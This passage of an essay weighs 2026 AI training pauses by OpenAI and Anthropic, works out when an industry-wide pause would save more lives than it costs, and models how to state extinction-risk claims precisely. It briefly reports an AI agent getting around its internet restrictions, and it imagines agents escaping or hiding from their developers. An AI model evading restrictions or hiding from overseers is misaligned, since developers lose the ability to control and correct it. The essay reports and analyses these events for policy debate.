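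Each pause in 2026 covered only part of a company's work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

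Both companies were responding to security failures that had already happened, so they had reason to pause without believing in even a 0.1% chance of extinction. These pauses show that companies can stop parts of their work at short notice, but they are poor evidence about what it would take to stop everyone for a year.

A long pause by the whole industry would need a much stronger case. If it delayed new medicines and a million people died as a result, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 8,300 to save as many lives, on average, as were lost, counting only people now alive. Ng puts the whole risk at only 1 in 10 million, which would make that impossible. If the risk were 0.38%, the pause would have to remove about 3% of it, and if the risk were 1%, a little over 1% of it. Most people would consider those reductions achievable, but a pause that held back only the more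 careful companies might achieve nothing or make matters worse.

President Trump's objection is that the United States could lose to China. He told reporters in September that he had no concerns about extinction, and he thought the United States was about a year ahead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown*). On that estimate, if China didn't pause too, a two-week pause would use up about 4% of the lead, and a year's pause all of it. Someone who accepts a high probability of extinction could therefore still oppose a pause by one country but support one that both countries observed.

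Ng worries that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms. This worry is justified for measures that only make sense if superintelligence is near. It is less justified for incident reporting, better computer security, or checks on who buys the materials for biological weapons, because these would also be useful against ordinary criminals.

### How to word a public claim

Much of the confusion over the September posts could have been avoided if each claim had stated the event, the date, the probability, the strength of the evidence and what would change the speaker's mind. A worried researcher who now says that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" might say instead:

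> "I'd guess there is a 3% chance that AI kills every human by the end of 2030 if companies carry on as they are. There is some evidence that AI will become capable of this, but almost none about what would happen next. I'd lower my estimate to 1% if a year of compulsory reporting turned up no serious escapes, and raise it to 6% if agents hid from their developers for months."

Someone who thinks these fears are science fiction could be equally precise:

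> "I've seen no good evidence that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030. I put the chance below 1 in 100,000, mainly because killing everyone would be so physically difficult. Nobody has tested that difficulty against an opponent cleverer than we are, so I could be badly wrong. I'd raise my estimate to 1 in 1,000 if an AI system ran a biology laboratory for months without human help."

The numbers are only examples. Without the condition "if companies carry on as they are", nobody can tell whether the speaker has already accounted for new safeguards.

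Journalists can do the same in a headline, such as "Anthropic researcher guesses there's more than a 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036." This headline keeps Hubinger's event, date and lower bound, and the word "guesses" indicates that he published no calculation.

Speakers should put any demand for action in a separate sentence and give the probability below which they would stop supporting it. Someone might want compulsory incident reporting even if the risk were 1 in 10 million, but an industry-wide pause only if it were above 0.5%. If the worried researcher and the sceptic both did this, they might find that they agreed about reporting and disagreed only about the pause.
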